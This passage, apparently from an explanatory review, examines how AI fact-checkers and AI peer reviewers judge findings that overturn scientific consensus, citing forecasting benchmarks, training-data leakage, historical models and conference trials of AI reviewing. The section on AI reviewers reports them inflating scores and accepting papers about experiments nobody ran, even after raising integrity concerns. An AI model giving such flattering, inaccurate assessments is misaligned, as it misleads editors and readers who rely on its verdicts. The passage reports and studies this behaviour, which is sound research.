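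In copper-based superconductors, the adjustment shifted the apparent consensus towards charge density waves, which are regular patterns in how electrons are distributed. In superconductors made of a single element, it shifted the apparent consensus away from the textbook explanation, the interaction between electrons and vibrations of the crystal. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting may reveal emerging reinterpretations. But the second shift could also be a side effect of discounting older methods or of a few highly cited papers.

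There is no agreed answer to check either version against. The scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the prompt and varied most when they changed the model. But a stable score can still misrepresent the evidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that citations do not necessarily reflect truth, and their system cannot distinguish citations that support a paper from those that criticise it.

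### Dates, sources and methods

Dates are useful if they show when researchers gathered the evidence. A page's publication date can mislead, since anyone can republish an old claim. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Labels marking a text as replaced helped in the tests on corrected law, but a new finding has no such label yet. A fact-checker can also weigh dates together with relevance. In *CAAFC* (2026), three models voted on whether a claim's original evidence or newly retrieved web evidence was better, based partly on whether each was up to date. In one set of 245 claims that all three had misjudged, they chose the original evidence for 63.

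Information about sources helps to expose crude fakes. In Hu and colleagues' hardest test, hiding web addresses lowered accuracy by about nine points, and swapping the addresses of correct and false documents lowered it by 23.6 points. But a prestigious name can make a false claim more convincing. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used invented findings and institutions, Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted 54% of the false conclusions when the documents named a prestigious institution and 8% when they named an obscure one. A system that relies on prestige would also undervalue a correct result from a little-known laboratory.

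Fact-checkers could address the problem of empty searches with a separate verdict, "new and uncorroborated", for claims that a primary source supports but no independent study has tested. In February 2015, readers would have learned from this verdict that the LEAP result had direct evidence behind it and that nobody had yet repeated the trial. A convincing fabrication might receive the same verdict, but the system would not have presented it as established. None of these studies tested such a label, so its effect on error rates is unknown.

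The label would still not indicate how good the new evidence is, which depends on the study's methods. Ai and colleagues tried replacing their trained scoring program with ordinary language models. They instructed the models not to judge a conflict by the number of papers on each side, because one high-quality paper can outweigh several weaker ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ProClaim agreed with the databases on about 76% of 200 claims, compared with 77% for the trained program, so the instruction did not clearly reduce agreement. The test could not show whether it helps with reversals, because the correct answers came from the consensus.

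Models can find faults in how a study is used as evidence if instructed to look for them. Ghafoor and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full text of real studies along with 84 false claims that misrepresented them. With a short prompt, GPT-5 marked 32.5% of the claims as incorrect. With detailed fact-checking instructions, it marked 74.6%, and 82% of the separate lines of reasoning in its explanations either matched an expert's or passed further checks. Claude Opus 4.7 never exceeded 45%. Because every claim was false, a prompt that made GPT-5 more likely to reject any claim would also have raised its score. Researchers would need to test the same instructions on correct claims, including some that overturn the consensus, to learn whether they improve GPT-5's judgement or only make it reject more claims.

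## Tests on results published after the model's training ended

A model can't have memorised the outcome of an experiment first reported after its training ended. New results therefore show how a model judges findings when it has no memorised answer. Researchers describe a recent experiment and ask the model to predict the outcome, or to choose between the real outcome and an altered one. The main risk is leakage, in which the training text already contains information about the result, for example because a preprint came out months before the published paper.

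### Choosing the real abstract

BrainBench, an early test of this kind, used models that are long superseded. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and paired each with a version in which neuroscientists had changed the result. Fifteen models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. The human figure rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item. The models also did better than the experts on a second set, altered by GPT-4. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes typical changes in that set, such as switching the roles of brain regions or turning "decreases" into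 "increases".

The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the words lower probability. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model state a verdict. A model therefore gets an item wrong whenever the real result has a higher perplexity than the altered one.

Several checks suggest that the models weren't remembering the papers or spotting clumsy edits. They did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods in the rest of the abstract. They were also no more accurate on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier papers had more time to leak into the training data. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. The skill therefore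 seems to come from statistical patterns linking methods to results, and a finding that overturns consensus breaks such a pattern.

### Harder predictions

Later tests require more than a choice between two abstracts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after March 2025. Some offer three or four options, while others require a number or a description of the outcome. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Guessing alone gives 50% on BrainBench but almost nothing on a question that asks for a number, so the drop from BrainBench's 81% doesn't mean that newer models are worse.

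Models forecast experimental results well in economics, where many effects are small. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of experiments and compared their forecasts with the published effects. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 if the average effect in the other papers had been used as the forecast.

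Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ruled out leakage by asking about experiments they had not yet run. Predictions from Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five models, explained about half of the variation in the outcomes.

### Does accuracy fall when the result is surprising?

The main figures from these studies average over expected and surprising results. If a tenth of the results in BrainBench were surprising, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 81% by getting 90% of the others right.

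SciPredict comes closest to providing a breakdown. Its human experts rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were also less accurate on questions that people rated as less feasible or more difficult. The models' own ratings did not indicate their accuracy, which was about 20% however confident they were.

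A result is surprising if it contradicts a firm expectation, not merely if it was hard to predict. The experts gave their ratings before they knew the results, so a low rating means that they had no firm expectation. The surprising results are among the roughly 20% of "highly feasible" questions that the experts got wrong. The models' accuracy on those questions would be much more informative about how they judge findings that overturn consensus.

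The model's errors in Vivalt's test suggest the same thing, since unusually large errors on a few papers account for much of the total. But a large error shows only that the result was far from the model's prediction. To learn whether models do worse on results that surprised experts, researchers would need forecasts that experts made before publication.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) provides evidence that surprising papers look improbable to models. Zhang and Evans measured the perplexity of more than two million papers published just after the training cutoffs of five small open models. Average perplexity was higher for papers in year-end lists of breakthroughs and for papers that a panel of 11 scientists had named as surprising. BrainBench's scoring rule could therefore work against such papers. However, BrainBench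 compares two versions of the same paper, while the study compared different papers. If a paper's topic and methods are unusual, both versions will look improbable, and the model may still prefer the right one.

BrainBench provides weak evidence that models and people find different results hard to predict. The correlation between item difficulty for experts and for a model was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Each item had only about five human answers, so chance probably lowered the first figure. If the difference is real, several models voting on a claim would tend to make the same mistake, and a human expert would be more likely than another model to catch it.

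### Predicting a result and weighing the evidence for it

All of these tests measure a model's prior. A fact-checker needs good priors, but a poor forecast doesn't show that the model would wrongly reject the finding after seeing the evidence. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2014 predicts that infants who avoid peanut will have fewer allergies. The LEAP trial proves this wrong, but the prediction was reasonable given the earlier advice, and the model might still accept the result after receiving the data. Another model might predict the result correctly and then misread the paper.

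CUSP, a set of questions about scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, requires something closer to a verdict from the model. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether researchers would show a particular result by a particular date, and also asked about altered versions of each result. On advances after their training cutoffs, the models were right 45% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

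One question was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain type of opioid strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", on the grounds that such a new and narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. It answered "yes" to an altered version in which the drug does not strengthen the pain relief. Both answers were wrong, because researchers had shown the strengthening effect by that date.

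The low forecasts don't establish a penalty on new findings, because the question combines whether a claim is true with whether anyone will publish evidence for it by a given month. A model could rate a claim as true and still give it a low forecast. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, so newness can't explain its poor results. When it had to choose which of four approaches would lead to an advance, it was right 79% of the time. It can often recognise a promising method, but these yes-or-no questions reveal little about how it would judge the finished paper.

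A better test would record the probability a model gives each result before and after it receives the paper, and would include both surprising and expected results. In FutureBench, models given reports of events that happened after their training cutoffs accepted false reports about as readily as true ones. A model could therefore give a result a low probability before reading the paper and still accept the paper's claims too readily.

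### How much leakage matters

Leakage can make a model look much better at prediction than it is. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting, models were up to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. On questions free of leakage, the advantage of large online models over local ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared early in some form, and the models recalled results from some of those papers.

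Leakage doesn't inflate every score. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover published findings by doing the research themselves. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the agents did not consistently do better on findings published before their training cutoff. Knowing a result may help less when a system has to carry out the experiment, though scores varied widely between tasks.

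*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore what they knew still benefited from knowing the outcomes. The gap between simulated and real ignorance was larger for models trained to reason, even though their written reasoning contained fewer explicit references to later events.

Famous reversals are especially hard to use as tests of a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of competing explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were made up. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names and in 48% when the researchers disguised them. Its score fell from 100% to 50% on the dispute over quasicrystals, a form of ordered matter that Linus Pauling argued was ordinary crystals grown together. Its score on relativity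 stayed at 100% because it could still recognise the formula. The disguise also removed the physical meaning of the quantities, so the lower scores might partly reflect missing information. Even so, the high score with real names doesn't show that a model can judge a reversal on its merits.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model from scratch on text that predates historical reversals is a cleaner way to use them as tests. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other historical models, including GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930. They questioned each model on 1,744 historical events. The table gives the share of events for which a model supplied correct information that was not in the question. Correct answers about events after a model's cutoff indicate leakage. The last column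 shows how versions of the models without conversational training scored on easy multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

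The low leakage rates understate how many later events the training text covers, because a model that recalls few events from its own period will also miss most of those that leaked in. If each model recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, its training text would cover roughly 1.5% to 3% of the later events. Even if the average is low, a few leaked pages about relativity could spoil a test on that subject.

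It is hard to keep text written after a model's cutoff date out of its training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that the library had catalogued under the year it began. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that Talkie-1930 has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. For a Chinese model intended to use only text from up to 1840, Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated books by the dynasty named in their opening lines, but the program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After thorough corrections, the collection still contained at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

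Modern knowledge can also enter a historical model when its developers train it to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers used Claude models to grade its answers and converse with it. TypewriterLM's developers built every training answer from the words of old documents, but they still used modern models to help select the examples.

Prompting a modern model to imitate the past is much cheaper, but it works poorly. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025), experts judged whether answers could have come from a writer in 1914, and accepted 64% of GPT-4o's. They accepted 80% of the answers from a smaller model trained on period passages, but could still often pick out the genuine text. In *Chronologic* (2026), Talkie-1930 scored 87.7 on fidelity to the date, compared with 76.7 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only 22.6 on knowledge of the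 period, compared with Gemini's 98.2.

### The 1911 test and evidence for new physics

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether such a model could produce general relativity if given all knowledge from before 1911, according to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Einstein completed the theory in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests supplying only the observations available before relativity and some consistency requirements, and names the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt.

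The 1911 test measures whether a system can invent general relativity, which is much harder than fact-checking. A system that fails could still recognise that the evidence supports the theory once somebody explains it. A useful version for fact-checkers would give the system both the theory and the observations, then have it estimate how probable the theory is.

A model's training cutoff determines which discoveries can be used to test it. TypewriterLM's training text could include special relativity, published in 1905, but not general relativity. Talkie-1930's could include both, as well as much of quantum theory. GPT-1900 is the best suited of the three to a test on special relativity or quanta, but it is also the weakest model.

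One version of GPT-1900 did receive evidence for the new physics. Its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), radiation from hot bodies, and radioactive decay. The model had to explain why its 19th-century physics could not account for the observations, so the task presupposed that the old physics had failed. The developer had also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train the model to reason about such contradictions. Its score of 0.58 on the physics evaluation therefore can't show whether a model that knows only the old physics would give it up because of the evidence. A fairer task would let the model defend the old theory, blame the experiment or say that it can't decide.

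Even then, a wrong answer might only show that the model is weak. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, gets 77% of the school science questions right, well above all three historical models. Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program from examples in the prompt. The only correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example. A model that learns so little from its prompt may be unable to follow an argument for relativity.

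Comparing the historical model with a modern model of the same design, such as the one Levine and colleagues trained on web text, would show how much the old text reduces general ability. It would not settle the question about relativity, because the modern model has already learned the answer. The historical model should also be tested on a later result that fits the physics in its training text, with evidence as strong and as easy to follow as the evidence for relativity. If it rejects both results, it probably can't use the evidence. If it accepts the expected result but rejects relativity, bias toward the old theory is a likely explanation.

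## How AI reviewers treat papers that break with earlier work

AI reviewers assist or replace human referees, who have biases of their own. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal referees manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Referees whose manuscript contradicted their theoretical views rated it much lower and found more fault with its methods.

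Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. On average, papers with lower referee scores later received fewer citations, so the referees' judgement had some value. But the journals rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most, 12 of them without sending them to referees. Citations don't prove that a paper was correct or that it overturned earlier work.

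Reviewers of grant proposals also seem to penalize novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment that randomly assigned proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel ones received lower scores. Referees may also reward papers for fitting into the literature without saying that they do. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared papers with high and low scores from 46 conferences and found that the way a paper connected itself to existing work helped explain its score, though the referees' written comments rarely mentioned this. An AI reviewer that learns from past scores could therefore pick up this preference even if no reviewing guideline contains it.

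### Scores for disruptive papers

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested whether AI reviewers share the preference for work that builds on what came before. They took 28,033 papers from OpenReview, a website where conferences publish their reviews, and had nine models with downloadable parameters score them from 1 to 10. For a smaller set of papers with citation records, they compared the scores with the disruption index. This index depends on which works later papers cite:

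disruption index = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

*A* is the number of later papers that cite the work but nothing in its reference list, *B* the number that cite both, and *C* the number that cite only something in the reference list. If *A* is 40 and *B* and *C* are each 30, the index is (40 − 30)/100, or 0.1. The index approaches 1 when nearly all later papers cite the work without its references, and −1 when nearly all cite both.

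The table shows how review scores correlate with several measures of what happened to the papers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Human scores | Model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | −0.09 | negative, −0.21 at the strongest |
| Novelty of reference combinations | −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 for most models |
| Conventionality of reference combinations | −0.13 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
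| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 at the highest |

Humans and models both gave lower scores to more disruptive papers. The most extreme of nine results was a correlation of −0.21 between disruptiveness and gpt-oss-120b's scores. Disruptiveness therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in that model's scores, compared with about 1% for the human scores. In a later test on the same kind of data, Akella and colleagues had usable scores from gpt-oss-120b for 339 papers. With a sample of that size, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1, so chance could explain some of the gap between the model and the humans.

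The novelty row is hard to interpret because it is based on a score that is low when a paper cites an unusual combination of journals, and it is unclear whether the score was reversed. If it was not, the positive figures mean that models preferred familiar combinations and the negative one means that humans preferred unusual ones. That would fit Akella and colleagues' suggestion that models favour work combining familiar elements.

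The disruption index is also only a rough proxy for overturning the consensus. A new software tool can replace an older one in reference lists without contradicting any claim. But a refutation can have a low index because later papers cite it together with the claim it refuted. An article on the history of peanut advice would probably cite both the LEAP trial and the advice from 2000, which counts towards *B* and lowers the trial's index. The index also doesn't measure whether a paper was correct or how good its evidence was. A reviewer who marked disruptive papers down because they had weaker experiments would produce the same negative correlation as one who disliked their conclusions.

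### Too many acceptances

AI reviewers more often err by being too generous. Akella and colleagues report that the models scored papers 3 to 5 points above human reviewers. That can't be the average, because models given the full text missed the human scores by an average of only 2.1 to 3.4 points, counting errors in both directions. The figure fits the weakest papers better, since the models missed by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated 3 or lower, compared with about 1 point or less on papers rated 7 or higher.

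Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98% of them, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about 67%. The researchers call 67% close to the human benchmark, but Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, gives the conference's real acceptance rate as under 25%. Both figures could be correct if accepted papers are overrepresented in the dataset. Even the two stricter models did very poorly at picking the papers the conference had accepted, so a realistic acceptance rate doesn't show that a model judges papers well.

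AI reviewers also accept fabricated papers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that AI agents had written about experiments nobody had run. Some of these reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. In Thelwall's tests, models that had to look for errors in published articles alleged errors in almost all of them.

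Some AI reviewers are stricter than others. *Research Analysis*, a personal project, compares three AI reviewers at one conference. Their average scores on a six-point scale were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, and on about half of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. A journal's choice of model could therefore affect a paper's score more than anything in the manuscript.

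A lenient AI reviewer can still penalize disruptive papers, but the penalty is harder to see. Suppose it gives most papers an 8 and equally good disruptive ones a 7.5. A journal that publishes everything above 6 would accept both, but a conference with room for a quarter of its submissions has to rank them, and half a point can decide the outcome. Studies that report only the reviewer's acceptance rate won't show the penalty.

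### Recognising what is new

To treat a new finding fairly, a reviewer must recognise that it is new. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared reviews by eight older models with human reviews of 676 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. They labelled every strength and weakness by topic. The models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it, whereas human reviewers did both. Most of the models' criticism concerned whether the methods and experiments were sound. Because all the papers had been rejected, the study is better evidence of weaknesses the models missed than of merits they missed.

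*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models assess novelty alone. For 1,684 papers from a language-technology conference, the researchers gave models the sentences from the introduction that described what was new. They then compared the models' assessments with the human reviewers' comments. Even the best of the 19 models covered only about 27% of the points that humans had made. GPT-4o made fewer negative comments and more neutral ones than the humans did. A model trained on past reviews was harsher, and the researchers warn that such models may invent faults.

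NovBench's design limits what a model could have done. An introduction gives the authors' own account of what is new, which nobody can check without knowing the earlier work. Retrieving other documents did not help much and usually made the comments match the paper's claims less closely. The human reviews were mostly of accepted papers, so the benchmark contains few cases where reviewers thought a paper had nothing new.

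Novelty also covers more than overturning earlier findings. The LEAP trial used an ordinary randomised design to answer an old question, and only its result was startling, so a model that rewards new methods might find little to praise in it. A model can also praise a paper as novel because its authors say so and still disbelieve the result. Liu and colleagues cite a small study of 139 Austrian grant proposals that comes closer to a real choice. Humans were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not. In the 2016 experiment, by contrast, human evaluators marked highly novel proposals down, so human reviewers do not consistently favour or oppose novelty either.

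### Better reviews are not the same as fairer verdicts

Recent models write very good reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) studied AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with only the manuscript and the guidelines for human reviewers, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones. To test for a bias toward machine-written prose, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

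According to Times Higher Education, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals ranked only ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time (26 of 30 judgements, if each editor ranked every pair). King and Worthington found no invented sources in the AI reviews, and incorrect claims were about a third as common as in the human ones. The human reviews were a demanding comparison, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey had rated the reviews of their papers as high or very high quality.

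Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The largest comparison of individual criticisms also favours a recent model, though not on every measure. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the human reviewers' criticisms were more often correct (92%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.2).

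Neither study measured openness to findings that overturn the consensus. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers help the author revise rather than decide whether a journal should publish the paper, so the reviews that King and Worthington compared did not have to contain a verdict. A review of the LEAP paper in early 2015 could have listed real limitations of the trial, suggested useful analyses and recommended rejection because the result contradicted official advice. Editors would rightly prefer that review to a vague paragraph recommending acceptance, even though its verdict would have been a false rejection. A model could get better at writing such detailed reviews without becoming more likely to accept a correct finding that overturns the consensus.

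King and Worthington warn that although AI benefits individual researchers, it may make science as a whole more uniform, because language models tend towards conventional and majority views. They base this warning on other people's research, since their own experiment did not examine the collective effects of AI reviewing. King also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science.

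A small study of literature reviews suggests how the drift can happen. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had one model write two reviews of changes in food systems, one from papers it had selected itself and one from papers that researchers had selected from the same 280. The two selections shared only 20% of their papers. The first review was mainstream and politically neutral, and the second was critical and attentive to power, although nobody had asked for either. The model could write from a minority view when given the right papers, but it rarely selected them itself.

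In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists most often objected that an AI reviewer did not know what their field considers normal. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle-physics paper for not releasing everything needed to repeat the analysis. An expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internal and that nobody expects authors to publish it. A reviewer that does not know a field's habits may also be less attached to its orthodoxies. But the second most common complaint was that AI reviewers demanded too much, and a reviewer can block a correct finding that overturns earlier work by asking for one more experiment. Kim and colleagues studied only papers that journals eventually published, so they could not measure how often that happens.

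### Three referees or one referee three times

Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because different reviewers may make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct paper. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three reject it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same prompt, they will usually make the same mistake, and the probability can be close to 30%.

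The next table covers situations in between, on the assumption that the referees share a single verdict in a fraction *c* of cases and decide independently in the rest. The correlation between their verdicts is then *c*.

| Correlation *c* | All three wrongly reject | At least two wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| 0.9 | 27.3% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

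The harm from correlated errors depends on how a journal combines its referees' reports. Correlated errors raise the chance of a wrong rejection about elevenfold if one favourable report is enough for acceptance, but by less than half if the majority decides. Independence can even hurt a paper that most referees would misjudge. If each referee has a 60% chance of error, the majority of three independent referees will be wrong 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single referee.

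Correlated errors among reviewers probably matter most after the first rejection. An author rejected by one journal can try another with different referees. If five journals each had an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the paper, all five would do so only about 0.2% of the time. If all five relied on the same model, resubmitting would add little chance of acceptance. The highly cited medical papers that Siler and colleagues studied reached readers because other journals judged them differently.

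In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue against AI reviewing because AI reviewers' errors are correlated, since the models learned from similar data, while some human errors cancel out when editors combine reviews. In their tests, scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The 0.49 is not a direct measure of shared mistakes, because good referees should also agree that a good paper is better than a bad one. Tuning may also close the gap between AI and human scores. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* describes a Stanford system, adjusted using past conference reviews, whose scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two humans' scores agree with each other.

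Human referees are not fully independent either, because they learned from the same textbooks and may all think a claim is wrong if every textbook denies it. Their verdicts still vary a great deal. Kim and colleagues note that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees separately review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and 2021, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This randomness is unfair to authors, but it means that an unorthodox paper rejected by one group of referees has a real chance of being accepted by another.

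### A narrower range of opinion

AI reviewers also write similar reviews. Baumann and colleagues examined all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Detection software had classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated. To measure similarity, the researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording. AI-generated reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than the rest, at 0.486 against 0.467 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

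The difference was larger when the researchers generated reviews of 60 papers themselves. AI reviews of the same paper scored 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The score reflects both style and substance, but the gap grew when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

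Kim and colleagues have better evidence on substance, because they compared individual criticisms. They counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 5% of pairs from an AI reviewer and a human and about 3% of pairs from two humans. Replacing one human referee with one AI reviewer would therefore barely reduce the variety of criticism. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things that humans had criticised but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

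*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by humans than an individual human reviewer did, but this advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for the AI reviews' greater length.

### AI reviews at a large conference

The largest official trial of AI peer review took place at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on an OpenAI model that reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation.

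In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 49% agreed the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

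Editors can learn little from the trial about how AI reviewers treat unorthodox papers. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show how the reviews affected decisions, and the survey did not separate papers that contradicted earlier work from those that extended it. When the system assessed significance, its instructions limited the literature search to published work at relevant venues. This could matter for unorthodox papers because the first independent support for a surprising result often appears in a preprint, which the search would leave out.

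Reviewers also use AI outside official trials, as the ICLR figures suggest. ICML 2026, a third machine-learning conference, let some reviewers use language models for limited purposes and had others agree not to use them at all. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers hid marks in the papers, caught reviewers breaking that agreement in about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a result. Journals' rules differ even within one field. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* contrasts the *Journal of Finance*, where referees may draft reports with AI if they check the output, with Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics* and forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript.

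### Authors who write for the reviewer

Authors who know that a model will score their paper can revise it until it scores well. Baumann and colleagues tested this on 60 papers. They gave a language model each paper and its AI review, had the model rewrite the text without new experiments, and submitted the result to AI reviewers again. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, for about 25 cents per paper. The rewriting added hedges such as "may" and "suggests" along with emphatic words such as "robust", and the papers became more alike.

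If a bold claim lowers the score, the easiest way for an author to raise it is to present a finding that overturns the accepted view as a refinement of that view. The journal would then publish the evidence, but readers might not notice that it contradicts the accepted view. Authors could also avoid such projects altogether, as Nesseler (2026) predicts in an opinion article, *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*.

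Liu and colleagues worked out when such adaptation would sustain itself. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick look at superficial signs of quality. Let *x* be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. The advantage of each less desirable choice is then

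advantage of aiming for acceptance = α + β*y*

advantage of superficial reviewing = γ + κ*x*

In the worrying case, α and γ are negative, so exploration and careful review are more rewarding when everyone else practises them. But β and κ are positive and large enough to reverse this. Superficial reviewing makes safe papers more rewarding, and large numbers of safe papers make careful reviewing more burdensome.

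With the made-up values α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 6, authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. Under the same rules and rewards, both shares fall towards zero if they start at 30% but rise towards 100% if they start at 60%. When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster. A temporary programme of careful audits could therefore have a lasting effect if it pushed a field across the boundary between these two outcomes, while the effect of a weaker programme would fade. Liu and colleagues chose their values for illustration, so nobody knows which side of the boundary any real conference is on.

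### What journals could do

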